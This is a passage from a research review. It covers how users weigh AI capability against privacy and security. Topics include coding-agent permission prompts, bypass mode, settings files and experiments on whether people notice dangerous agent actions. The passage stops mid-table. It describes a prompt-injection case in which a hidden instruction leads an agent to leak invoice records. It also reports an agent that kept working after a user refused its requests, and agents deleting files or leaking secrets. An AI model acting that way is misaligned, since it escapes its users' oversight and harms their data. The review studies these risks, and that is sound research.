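Participants could also bid between 0 and 30 coins for a privacy label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price from the same range. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price, and everyone else paid nothing. Under this rule, your best bid is exactly what the label is worth to you, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing the label at a price you would have accepted.

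The label could not be worth more than 15 coins, because the personalised basket paid only 15 more than the standard one, which carried no risk. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, though they should have bid less than 15 because they had already accepted the risk. Those who had refused the AI bid 13.6 on average.

Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for certainty about privacy. But people in the lottery group, who were bidding to avoid a surcharge unrelated to their data, bid about as much as the others. Fifteen coins was also the midpoint of the range, so people who didn't understand the rule and bid at random would have averaged the same. Participants' later bids are better evidence of a specific dislike of leaks. Those who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins, while those who learned they had lost the lottery hardly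 changed theirs.

People who suffered a leak were much more likely to use the AI in the second round. The researchers suggest this may reflect habituation or resignation. A simpler explanation is that only people who chose the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, and people who choose it once tend to choose it again.

### Protections that users like less

A protection can also make a tool less attractive, even at no extra charge. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine kinds of control, then surveyed 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant rated how having each of four controls would change their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they would expect the chatbot to be.

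The table gives odds ratios comparing some of these controls with the ability to delete a conversation. A ratio of 0.25 means that the odds of giving a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion. For example, if 60% of people said that deletion would make them more willing to use a chatbot, about 27% would say the same of a control with that ratio.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
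|---|---|---|---|
| Delete account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Extra login step, such as a code by text message | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Switch for the chatbot's memory of past conversations | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Opt-out from training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Processing on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

(The study could not distinguish ratios of 0.74 or more from 1.)

Kwesi and colleagues say that the controls with low ratios reduce people's willingness to use a chatbot, but the ratios show only that people liked these controls less than deletion. On-device processing would have a low ratio even if everyone welcomed it, as long as they welcomed deletion much more.

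In their written answers, some participants objected to controls that got in the way, even though they recognised the protection. Participants rated the extra login step about as protective as deletion, and 109 described it favourably, but 22 objected to the delay or effort. Several said that a person in distress needs help immediately.

On-device processing did badly partly because many people did not know what it was. One participant thought it would let them continue a conversation on another device. Some of those who did understand it worried that a chatbot cut off from the cloud "wouldn't be so smart", and 22 participants in all expected it to be less capable. That was reasonable, since a phone can't run models as large as those in a data centre. But the survey gave no information about capability, so they marked the safer chatbot down for a weakness they had assumed.

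The opt-out from training had a different problem. Seeing it made people aware of a danger that many had not considered, and some doubted that the switch would work. About a third of all participants expressed such doubts about at least one control. A product that offers this switch may therefore seem riskier than one whose maker trains on conversations without mentioning it.

A protection that people like may not make them safer. About a third of participants said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open with a chatbot. If a control halves the chance of a leak but its users reveal things that would do twice as much harm if leaked, their expected loss stays the same.

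### Experiments that come close

Health researchers have done the most to test how people weigh an AI system's performance against the protection of their data. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) asked 802 Australians to choose between screening programmes. Screening is free in Australia, so the study used days of waiting for results in place of a price.

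Judging from the coefficients, participants would wait about 18 days longer for an AI that was more accurate than all radiologists instead of one more accurate than 75% of them. Privacy had no detectable effect on their choices, and the margins of error suggest that they would wait at most about three days longer for it. But the privacy options were mild. A woman's data would be used either only for her own care or, without identifying her, for research or to improve the service or the AI, and no option involved a breach.

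*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025) found much the same among 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, in the winter of 2022–23. They would pay about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month for a chatbot that was right 100% of the time instead of 60%, but only 0.8 yuan (12 cents) to stop it collecting their questions and answers. The second amount was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), a review of 27 such studies by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings.

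These rankings depend heavily on the options that researchers offer. The Hebei study paired a large difference in accuracy, between a chatbot that is wrong 40% of the time and one that is always right, with a modest difference in data collection. If the study had instead compared 95% with 100% accuracy, and secrecy with the publication of named medical records, privacy might well have ranked first.

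Experiments outside health care have similar gaps. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, found that privacy and personalisation affected how interested 1,989 people in the US were in using AI for purposes ranging from administrative help to romance. *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations of trustworthy AI* asked crop advisers to choose between tools that differed in accuracy, precision, price and who owned the data. Lee and Yang (2026) registered a plan for an experiment with about 5,000 US adults, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*. The AI assistants in the experiment differ in performance, price, provider and conditions of access, but the plan lists no security feature.

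### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had people choose between a more capable AI tool and a more secure one. Existing studies set privacy against money, personalisation or accuracy. The leak in Erlei and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a security failure, but it could cost participants only 60 cents, and the AI offered them a slightly better basket of products rather than the ability to do more work.

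Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could show people who already use AI agents pairs of invented agents that differ in three ways:

- capability: the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes without help, from 60% to 90%
- security: the yearly chance that it destroys files or gives an attacker a password, from 0.1% to 3%
- price: from nothing to $60 a month

Choice experiments would also state how large the loss would be and who would bear it. The most useful result would be how much capability people would give up to avoid a given amount of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of tasks finished adds 0.03 to an agent's value and each percentage point of yearly risk subtracts 0.45. People would then give up 15 points of capability to avoid one point of risk. They would value an agent that finishes 90% of tasks with a 2% risk the same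 as one that finishes 75% with a 1% risk.

Including a price would let researchers compare what people would pay to avoid a risk with the p × L × s rule. If an incident costs the user $5,000, one percentage point of yearly risk has an expected cost of $50 a year, or about $4 a month. People who would pay only $1 a month to avoid it are giving the risk too little weight by this rule, while people who would pay $11 may be overestimating the risk or may just dislike uncertainty.

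A second group could see the same agents but learn that their employer would bear the loss. If their willingness to pay fell almost to zero, that would be strong evidence that people accept these risks because others bear the losses. Two more groups could see a range of probabilities instead of an exact figure, to test whether Erlei and colleagues' result extends to security. The Hebei study used a rule of thumb for sample size, which multiplies 500 by the largest number of levels in any feature, then divides by the number of questions times the number of options in each. With four levels, eight questions and two options, each group would need 125 people. The total of 500 is fewer than Erlei and colleagues recruited.

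Every description would have to state both capability and risk, and the two would have to vary independently. Otherwise participants would guess one from the other, like the people who assumed that on-device processing makes a chatbot less clever. Even then, some might not believe that an agent could be both the most capable and the safest. Researchers could ask how believable each agent seemed and check whether the sceptics chose differently.

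Researchers could add a second stage in which participants do paid programming tasks with the agent they picked. Participants would start with a bonus, and a random draw would take it away with the stated probability, much as Redmiles and colleagues did with their simulated bank account. Losing a bonus is much less serious than losing a client, but participants would be choosing under a deadline, with money at risk and an agent that really did finish more of the work.

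## What developers permit their coding agents to do

Many times a day, developers who use coding agents decide how much risk to accept, and those decisions leave records. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, with no prompts. In surveys, developers describe working more carefully. Some of this apparent conflict arises because the surveys and the records count different things. Neither directly shows how many developers knowingly trade security for capability.

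### What developers say they approve

Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

This suggests that developers pay some attention to risk, but the two actions can be parts of the same attack. An agent that has read a password leaks it only by sending it somewhere, often over the internet, and developers check that step least.

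Many developers keep the prompts on without reading them closely. In the survey, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% said they often approved some type of action without close review, so at least 27% must have done both. If the actions they approved this way were risky, the prompts protected them very little, and having to stop and click meant they gained much less speed than they would have in bypass mode. If the actions were familiar and harmless, approving them quickly was reasonable, as Wu and colleagues accept.

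Developers who review their agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can copy a login key without leaving any trace in the program it is writing. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

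Under the p × L × s rule, developers should give agents more freedom on tasks where less can go wrong. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people gave agents in 11 activities. About 53% gave a lot of autonomy for testing, and 39% did for security and compliance work. But the type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the answers, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Developers seem to rely more on personal habit than on calculating the risk of each task. However, most of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may come from developers adjusting to differences in risk that these categories miss. For example, "testing" can mean running a program in an empty folder or against a live customer database.

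### Developers who know of incidents approve more

Nearly three quarters of the respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as agent-written code that contained a password. Of these developers, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none.

Wu and colleagues express this gap as an odds ratio of about 3. The odds of approving without close review are 103 to 44, or about 2.3, for the developers who knew of incidents and 20 to 26, or about 0.77, for the others. The first group is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review (70% versus 43%), not three times as likely.

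Heavy use of agents could produce such a gap even if hearing about incidents had no effect on anyone. People who work with agents all day hear about more incidents, and they also have more prompts to answer. In this invented example, knowing about incidents makes no difference among heavy users or among light users:

| Often approve without close review | Know of an incident | Know of none |
|---|---|---|
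| Heavy users | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Light users | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All users | 92 of 140 (66%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |

The odds ratio for all users is about 2.2, entirely because heavy users are more likely both to know of incidents and to approve freely.

Wu and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited. The odds ratio fell from 3.02 to 2.76. Starting from the 43% among developers who knew of no incidents, a ratio of 2.76 implies about 68% among those who knew of at least one, so the adjustment removes very little of the gap. However, the margin of error runs from about 50% to 82%. The measures of use are also crude. Half the sample used agents daily, but one daily user might answer five prompts and another two hundred. Heavier use may therefore explain more of the gap than the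 adjustment could remove.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because developers who approve everything are more likely to have an incident of their own to report. So the survey is poor evidence that knowledge makes people careless, but better evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough to make them careful.

Unlike the surveys of shadow AI, it also reports how many people knew of a danger and took the risk anyway. About half the sample, 103 of 203, knew of an incident or worrying practice and often approved some actions without close review. This figure doesn't show how many knowingly traded security for capability, because people can be generally aware of the danger without recognising a dangerous command, and Wu and colleagues did not ask people why they approved.

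Wu and colleagues also found no significant link between developers' concerns and their use of safeguards in any of the 80 pairings they tested. Between 62% and 68% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about each of several dangers, including leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands. The test was weak, though, because most respondents were highly concerned and a sample of 203 would miss weak links. More concerned developers did take some privacy precautions more often, such as removing sensitive details before sending a request.

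### What developers refuse, and when they look closely

Developers describe much firmer limits when asked about permissions in general. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% to email or other personal information, and 56.1% to root, which is full control of the computer. Only 23.4% said they would never let one delete files, though 69.2% were less willing to allow this than other actions.

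Nearly all the developers (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense if they fear losing files, but much less if they fear leaks, because an agent that can read a password can also reveal it. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations they classified.

A rule such as "never sensitive data" is also harder to apply than to adopt, because a permission prompt may show only a command and not the files it will read. One interviewee, P12, refused several requests while fixing a bug with OpenAI's agent Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and P12 could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set.

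Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. They said they looked harder when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges (76.6%) or was unexpected (63.6%).

Several things made them look less closely, and these have different implications for whether a developer is making a knowing trade:

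- **Trust.** About 57% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. These people think the risk is small. They may be right about ordinary mistakes, but an agent's record of finishing tasks says little about how it will respond to a prompt injection that it has never met.
- **Time pressure.** P08 described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". A deadline raises the value of speed and leaves the risk as it was, so this is close to a knowing trade. P08 did test the result before shipping it, which would catch a broken program but not a leaked password.
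- **Familiarity.** A third of respondents had grown less careful about requests over time. P03 worried about permissions at first, then saw the same kinds of request again and again and "stopped caring". That is approval fatigue or simple habit, and P03 may not have been weighing anything up.

Information sometimes worked in the other direction. P12 had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

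The respondents were all volunteers whom the researchers reached through contacts, social media and online forums, and they described their own habits. People tend to overstate how carefully they read warnings, so the share who grew less careful is probably higher than the third who admitted it.

### What Anthropic's records show

Anthropic can see what Claude Code users actually do. Its main figures, from before it made auto mode the default, each count something different:

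| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected when the agent proposed them | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% |

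(Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, which can do almost anything the user can.)

The 97% approval rate is the most striking figure but the least informative. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfectly careful developer might refuse all 100, along with 200 harmless requests they didn't want. A developer who paid no attention and refused 300 at random would stop about three of the dangerous ones. Both would approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it still takes the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it. Testing it requires an experiment that plants a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

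The figure also leaves out users in bypass mode, who have taken the most risk and see no prompts. Users who have chosen "don't ask again" see fewer, so most approvals come from users who have kept their prompts. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in an earlier post, so refusals have fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may make fewer requests that should be refused.

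Claude Code can describe its plan before a large task, and users reject about two in five of these plans, so they are not simply approving everything. But a developer may reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, not because it seems unsafe. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, about 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% who had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

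The 62% would include both a user who once told the agent to stop asking before listing the files in a folder and one who has worked in bypass mode every day for a year. The 38% of users who had never told the agent to stop asking or used bypass mode are a more useful figure. That figure is compatible with Salerno and colleagues' survey, where 22.4% said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer to decide each time.

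Anthropic reports that 5% of the rules allow any shell command, and that another 43% cover programs such as Python that can run whatever code the agent writes. The second kind is nearly as permissive in practice, because an agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder directly can write a short Python script that deletes it. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

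Surveys suggest that letting an agent run unsupervised is much less common than the bypass figure implies. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that, in an April survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. However, that survey counted people, while Anthropic counted sessions. For example, if 10 of 100 developers always use bypass mode and run 30 sessions a week each, while the other 90 never use it and run 10 each, bypass mode accounts for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, although only 10% of the developers use it.

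### What developers' settings files show

When a Claude Code user tells the agent to stop asking about a command, the agent saves that permission in a settings file. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About one in five gave the agent blanket permission for each of three high-risk actions:

| What the agent could do without asking | Share of files |
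|---|---|
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download from, or send data to, any web address with a tool called curl | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to a shared project | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a shell and run any command | 2.6% |

Between 22% and 63% of the files allowed at least one of the first three actions, depending on how much these shares overlap, which is unknown. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything.

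Developers don't always grant broad permissions deliberately. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which may be much broader than the actions that prompted it. A developer who is tired of approving one Python script can end up permitting every Python program. Others may not know what a command can do. The second most common permission, in 29% of files, was for "find", a tool that searches for files but also has an option to run any other command on the files it finds.

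UpGuard concludes that many developers "prioritize convenience over long-term security", but also that they created the danger "inadvertently". These claims are inconsistent, because someone who exposes a computer inadvertently has not knowingly traded security for convenience.

Public files are also an unusual sample. Developers normally keep these settings out of the projects they share, so those who publish them may be less careful or less experienced than most, or they may have looked at the file and seen nothing worth hiding. Developers who have never saved a permission have none to publish, so broad permissions look more common than they are.

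Estimates of how common risky permissions are depend heavily on what researchers collect. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub projects, including instructions and connections to outside tools, and found broad permission to run commands in only 2.5%. Anthropic's figures, by contrast, imply that rules for programs like Python are more common among its users than in UpGuard's files. One reason may be that Anthropic counts a user with ten projects as having a rule if any one project has it, whereas UpGuard might have collected ten files from that user, nine of them without the rule. UpGuard also published its results in January, and such rules have since become more common.

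### How oversight changes with experience

Experienced users give their agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next. Anthropic argues that users are changing how they oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and may not be giving up any control.

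Interruptions increase partly because users no longer get approval prompts. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Without the prompts, they can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

The increase in freedom also has several possible explanations. Claude Code originally required approval for every action, so some users may have wanted more autonomy from the start and taken time to find the setting. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have preferred fewer prompts from the beginning. Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time to show that experience changes them.

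Some of the change could be a sensible response to better agents. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, each permission prompt prevents less harm for the same effort.

Whether watching can replace approval depends on the type of harm. Users seem to watch mainly for poor work. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though those five cover only about two-thirds of interruptions.

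Independent logs show the same kind of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over time. After about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish and then objected to what it had done. These developers are early adopters who know that others may read their logs, so they may supervise more closely than most.

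Objecting afterwards works well for bad code, which the agent can rewrite. But even a user who interrupts within seconds may be too late to prevent a deleted folder or a leaked password. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, yet 40% of the cases with a known outcome were beyond recovery.

Developers also say they watch more closely when work is important or risky, as 70.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents did, but other evidence casts doubt on this. Among the businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure someone, approved six of the seven types of action without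 close review more often than other developers did. A complex task isn't necessarily dangerous, and developers of critical systems may have other safeguards. But if people relaxed only when little was at stake, we would expect the opposite of both results.

### Which of these choices could be a knowing trade

Bypass mode is the best candidate for a trade of security for capability, because the name of its command-line option is a warning and the safer modes were slower or took more work to set up. Approving a single prompt is a much weaker candidate, because the prompt may not reveal the danger. A saved permission falls between the two, because it removes future interruptions but the user may not realise how much it allows.

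Even for bypass mode, the records don't show how much security the user gave up, which depends heavily on where the agent runs. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they were less attentive to requests there. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its bypass sessions ran in isolation, and UpGuard's files don't show this either. If half of Anthropic's did, only about one session in eight would combine bypass mode with a computer that held anything worth protecting.

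Both companies also gain from an alarming interpretation. Anthropic published its figures when it announced that auto mode would be the default, and the case for that change is stronger if people approve prompts without thinking. UpGuard sells security products and called the share of files that allowed deletion "shocking". There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, especially since Anthropic has little to gain from revealing that a quarter of its product's sessions start with the main protection off. The claims about what users were thinking deserve more suspicion, because neither company asked the users.

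Anthropic could fairly easily find out whether people who turn on bypass mode are accepting a serious risk for the sake of speed, see little risk, or are just tired of clicking. It could record whether each bypass session runs in an isolated environment, and occasionally ask users why they turned the mode on and what they think could go wrong.

How much security those users give up also depends on what the prompts would have stopped. Automatic approval was among the causes in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user the information needed to judge the request. If developers would have approved the dangerous command anyway, they lose almost no security by turning the prompts off, and they avoid many clicks.

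## Experiments on whether people notice the risks they approve

Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the permission prompts that each of 1,053 paid testers saw during a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

If the testers had been in bypass mode, all 1,053 commands would have gone through instead of 910, about 16% more. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode's automated check, which looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so their review would have added very little to the check.

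Prompts are much less worthwhile when users notice few of the dangerous commands. In the invented example earlier, prompts were worth answering if they prevented about one accident every two years. A developer who notices 13.6% of dangerous commands would have to face about four such commands a year for the prompts to prevent that many accidents.

The setting was artificial, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Some may have read the command and concluded, correctly, that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. The automated check was unlikely to take that into account, so the setting probably widened the gap between the testers and the check. Anthropic, which was promoting auto mode, also had an interest in a wide gap. Still, only a very large distortion could turn a reassuring true rate into 13.6%.

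The clicks also don't show what the testers noticed. *Are You Sure?* measured noticing directly. The researchers secretly compromised an AI agent, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with it, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Even "unsure" counted as noticing.

| Warning | Participants who noticed anything odd |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20% |
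| An alert that interrupted the task | 25% |

Only 24% noticed the opening disclaimer. The stronger warnings seem to have helped, although the difference between the reminder and the interrupting alert was about five people at most. Before the tasks, about 75% of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI. Participants recognised which tasks were risky and rated a medical one the most serious, but they noticed something wrong in that task only 7.3% of the time.

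Someone who noticed nothing can't have knowingly accepted the risk, so failing to notice is clearer evidence of inattention than the testers' clicks. But the researchers designed these problems to be hard to see, so missing them is more forgivable than approving a dangerous command shown on the screen.

### How much of this is fatigue

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue better than a considered acceptance of risk, because the commands were no less dangerous later in the session.

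Fatigue can't be the main reason for the overall result, though, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some of the decline may also come from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who click through prompts quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so the later group may have contained more people who never read them.

Attention could also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents submitted to public projects on GitHub. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

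Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the increase in approvals better than justified trust does, because the reviewers who came to approve more also commented less. But reviewers usually have less to object to in changes they approve, so more approvals would come with fewer comments whatever the cause. The researchers also had no measure of code quality, and the agents may have been improving.

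Two later results make a general collapse of attention less likely. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed the same data and confirmed the rise in approvals, but found that the comments had not become less varied, less technical or less useful as instructions. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, software engineers examined code just as thoroughly when it was labelled as AI-written, and spent longer on it.

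Reviewing code differs from answering permission prompts in that reviewers expect to find something wrong, which people clicking through prompts almost never do. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, the GitHub reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, whereas Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

### Rules that people write in advance

If people pay too little attention during a task, letting them decide what to allow beforehand might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the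 user had asked for.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated review passed to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

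| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

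The rules had so little effect because most of them left participants to decide case by case. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 by hand.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. For example, a ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride, and blanket permission would have allowed the lounge pass. But every action involving private information was overreach, so a ban there would have had no downside. In that category, 23 of 35 people still chose "ask", probably because they couldn't know in advance that they would never want an exception.

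It is harder to explain why these people then approved so much. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they answered fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action. Some of the difference in approval rates arises because people who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the count leaves out requests they would probably have refused. This can't explain the whole gap, because when automatic outcomes are included, overreach still went ahead 60% of the time in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

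Writing rules may have made people feel they had already been careful. Yan did not test this, although participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least. The groups may also have differed from the start, because 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules joined later without random assignment. But the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among only the people assigned at random.

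Most of these participants seem to have read the prompts. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling, a difference that blind clicking would not have produced. Many may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, particularly as the money was imaginary. Yan's experiment is therefore better evidence that people will accept a small, visible overreach than that they fail to notice one.

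These choices do not seem to have been very firm. Before the task, participants had said what they wanted the assistant to do in similar situations. Participants who had answered "never" later saw a prompt for the matching action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or forgotten what they had wanted.

### What the prompt shows

Reading a permission prompt carefully helps only if the prompt contains the information needed to spot the risk. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a user could read every word of the request and see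 nothing wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to introduce an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
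| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last interface showed the volunteer one statement that the attachment contained raw invoice records and would go to the auditor. It did not show whether this broke the user's instruction.

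Showing the consequence may well have improved decisions, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with showing the full history, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance.

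Supplying the missing facts had a clearer benefit, accounting for 22.5 of the 30.8 points by which unsafe approvals fell across the four interfaces. Many of the people who approved an unsafe request from a short description were therefore neither careless nor knowingly accepting a risk.

The better interfaces would look less attractive if unsafe requests were rare. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, moving from the short description to the consequence view would stop about 31 more unsafe actions over 10,000 requests. People would also refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 47 more hours deciding. In practice, they would probably stop reading long before the 10,000th request. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had given up reviewing what their agents showed them because there was too much of it.

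Differences in how often danger appeared may also help explain why the experiments' results varied so much. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 requests were overreach, and people asked to approve every action blocked 60% of them. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and volunteers who saw the short description refused 45% of those. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and refused it 13.6% of the time. The tasks and dangers differed too much for a proper comparison, but real work probably resembles Anthropic's experiment most closely in how rarely danger appears. An experiment that varied only how often danger appeared would be more informative.

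### Insecure code that works

When an AI writes insecure code, the user has to find a flaw in a program that appears to work, rather than refuse a dangerous request. The best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 33 people an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and had 14 others work without one. Most participants were students.

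Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one in four of the five tasks. For example, only 3% of those with the assistant wrote a secure program for signing a message, compared with 21% of the others. On average, they also rated their answers as more secure than the others rated theirs. People whose code was insecure trusted the assistant more than people whose code was secure, as one would expect if trust kept them from checking.

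This study is now mostly of historical interest because Codex is far weaker than current models. The sample was also small, and the overall difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for security training and experience.

A larger experiment did not find the same harm. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a website with user accounts. They assigned the developers to use no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, and told all of them to pay attention to security. They gave each working program one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

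| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
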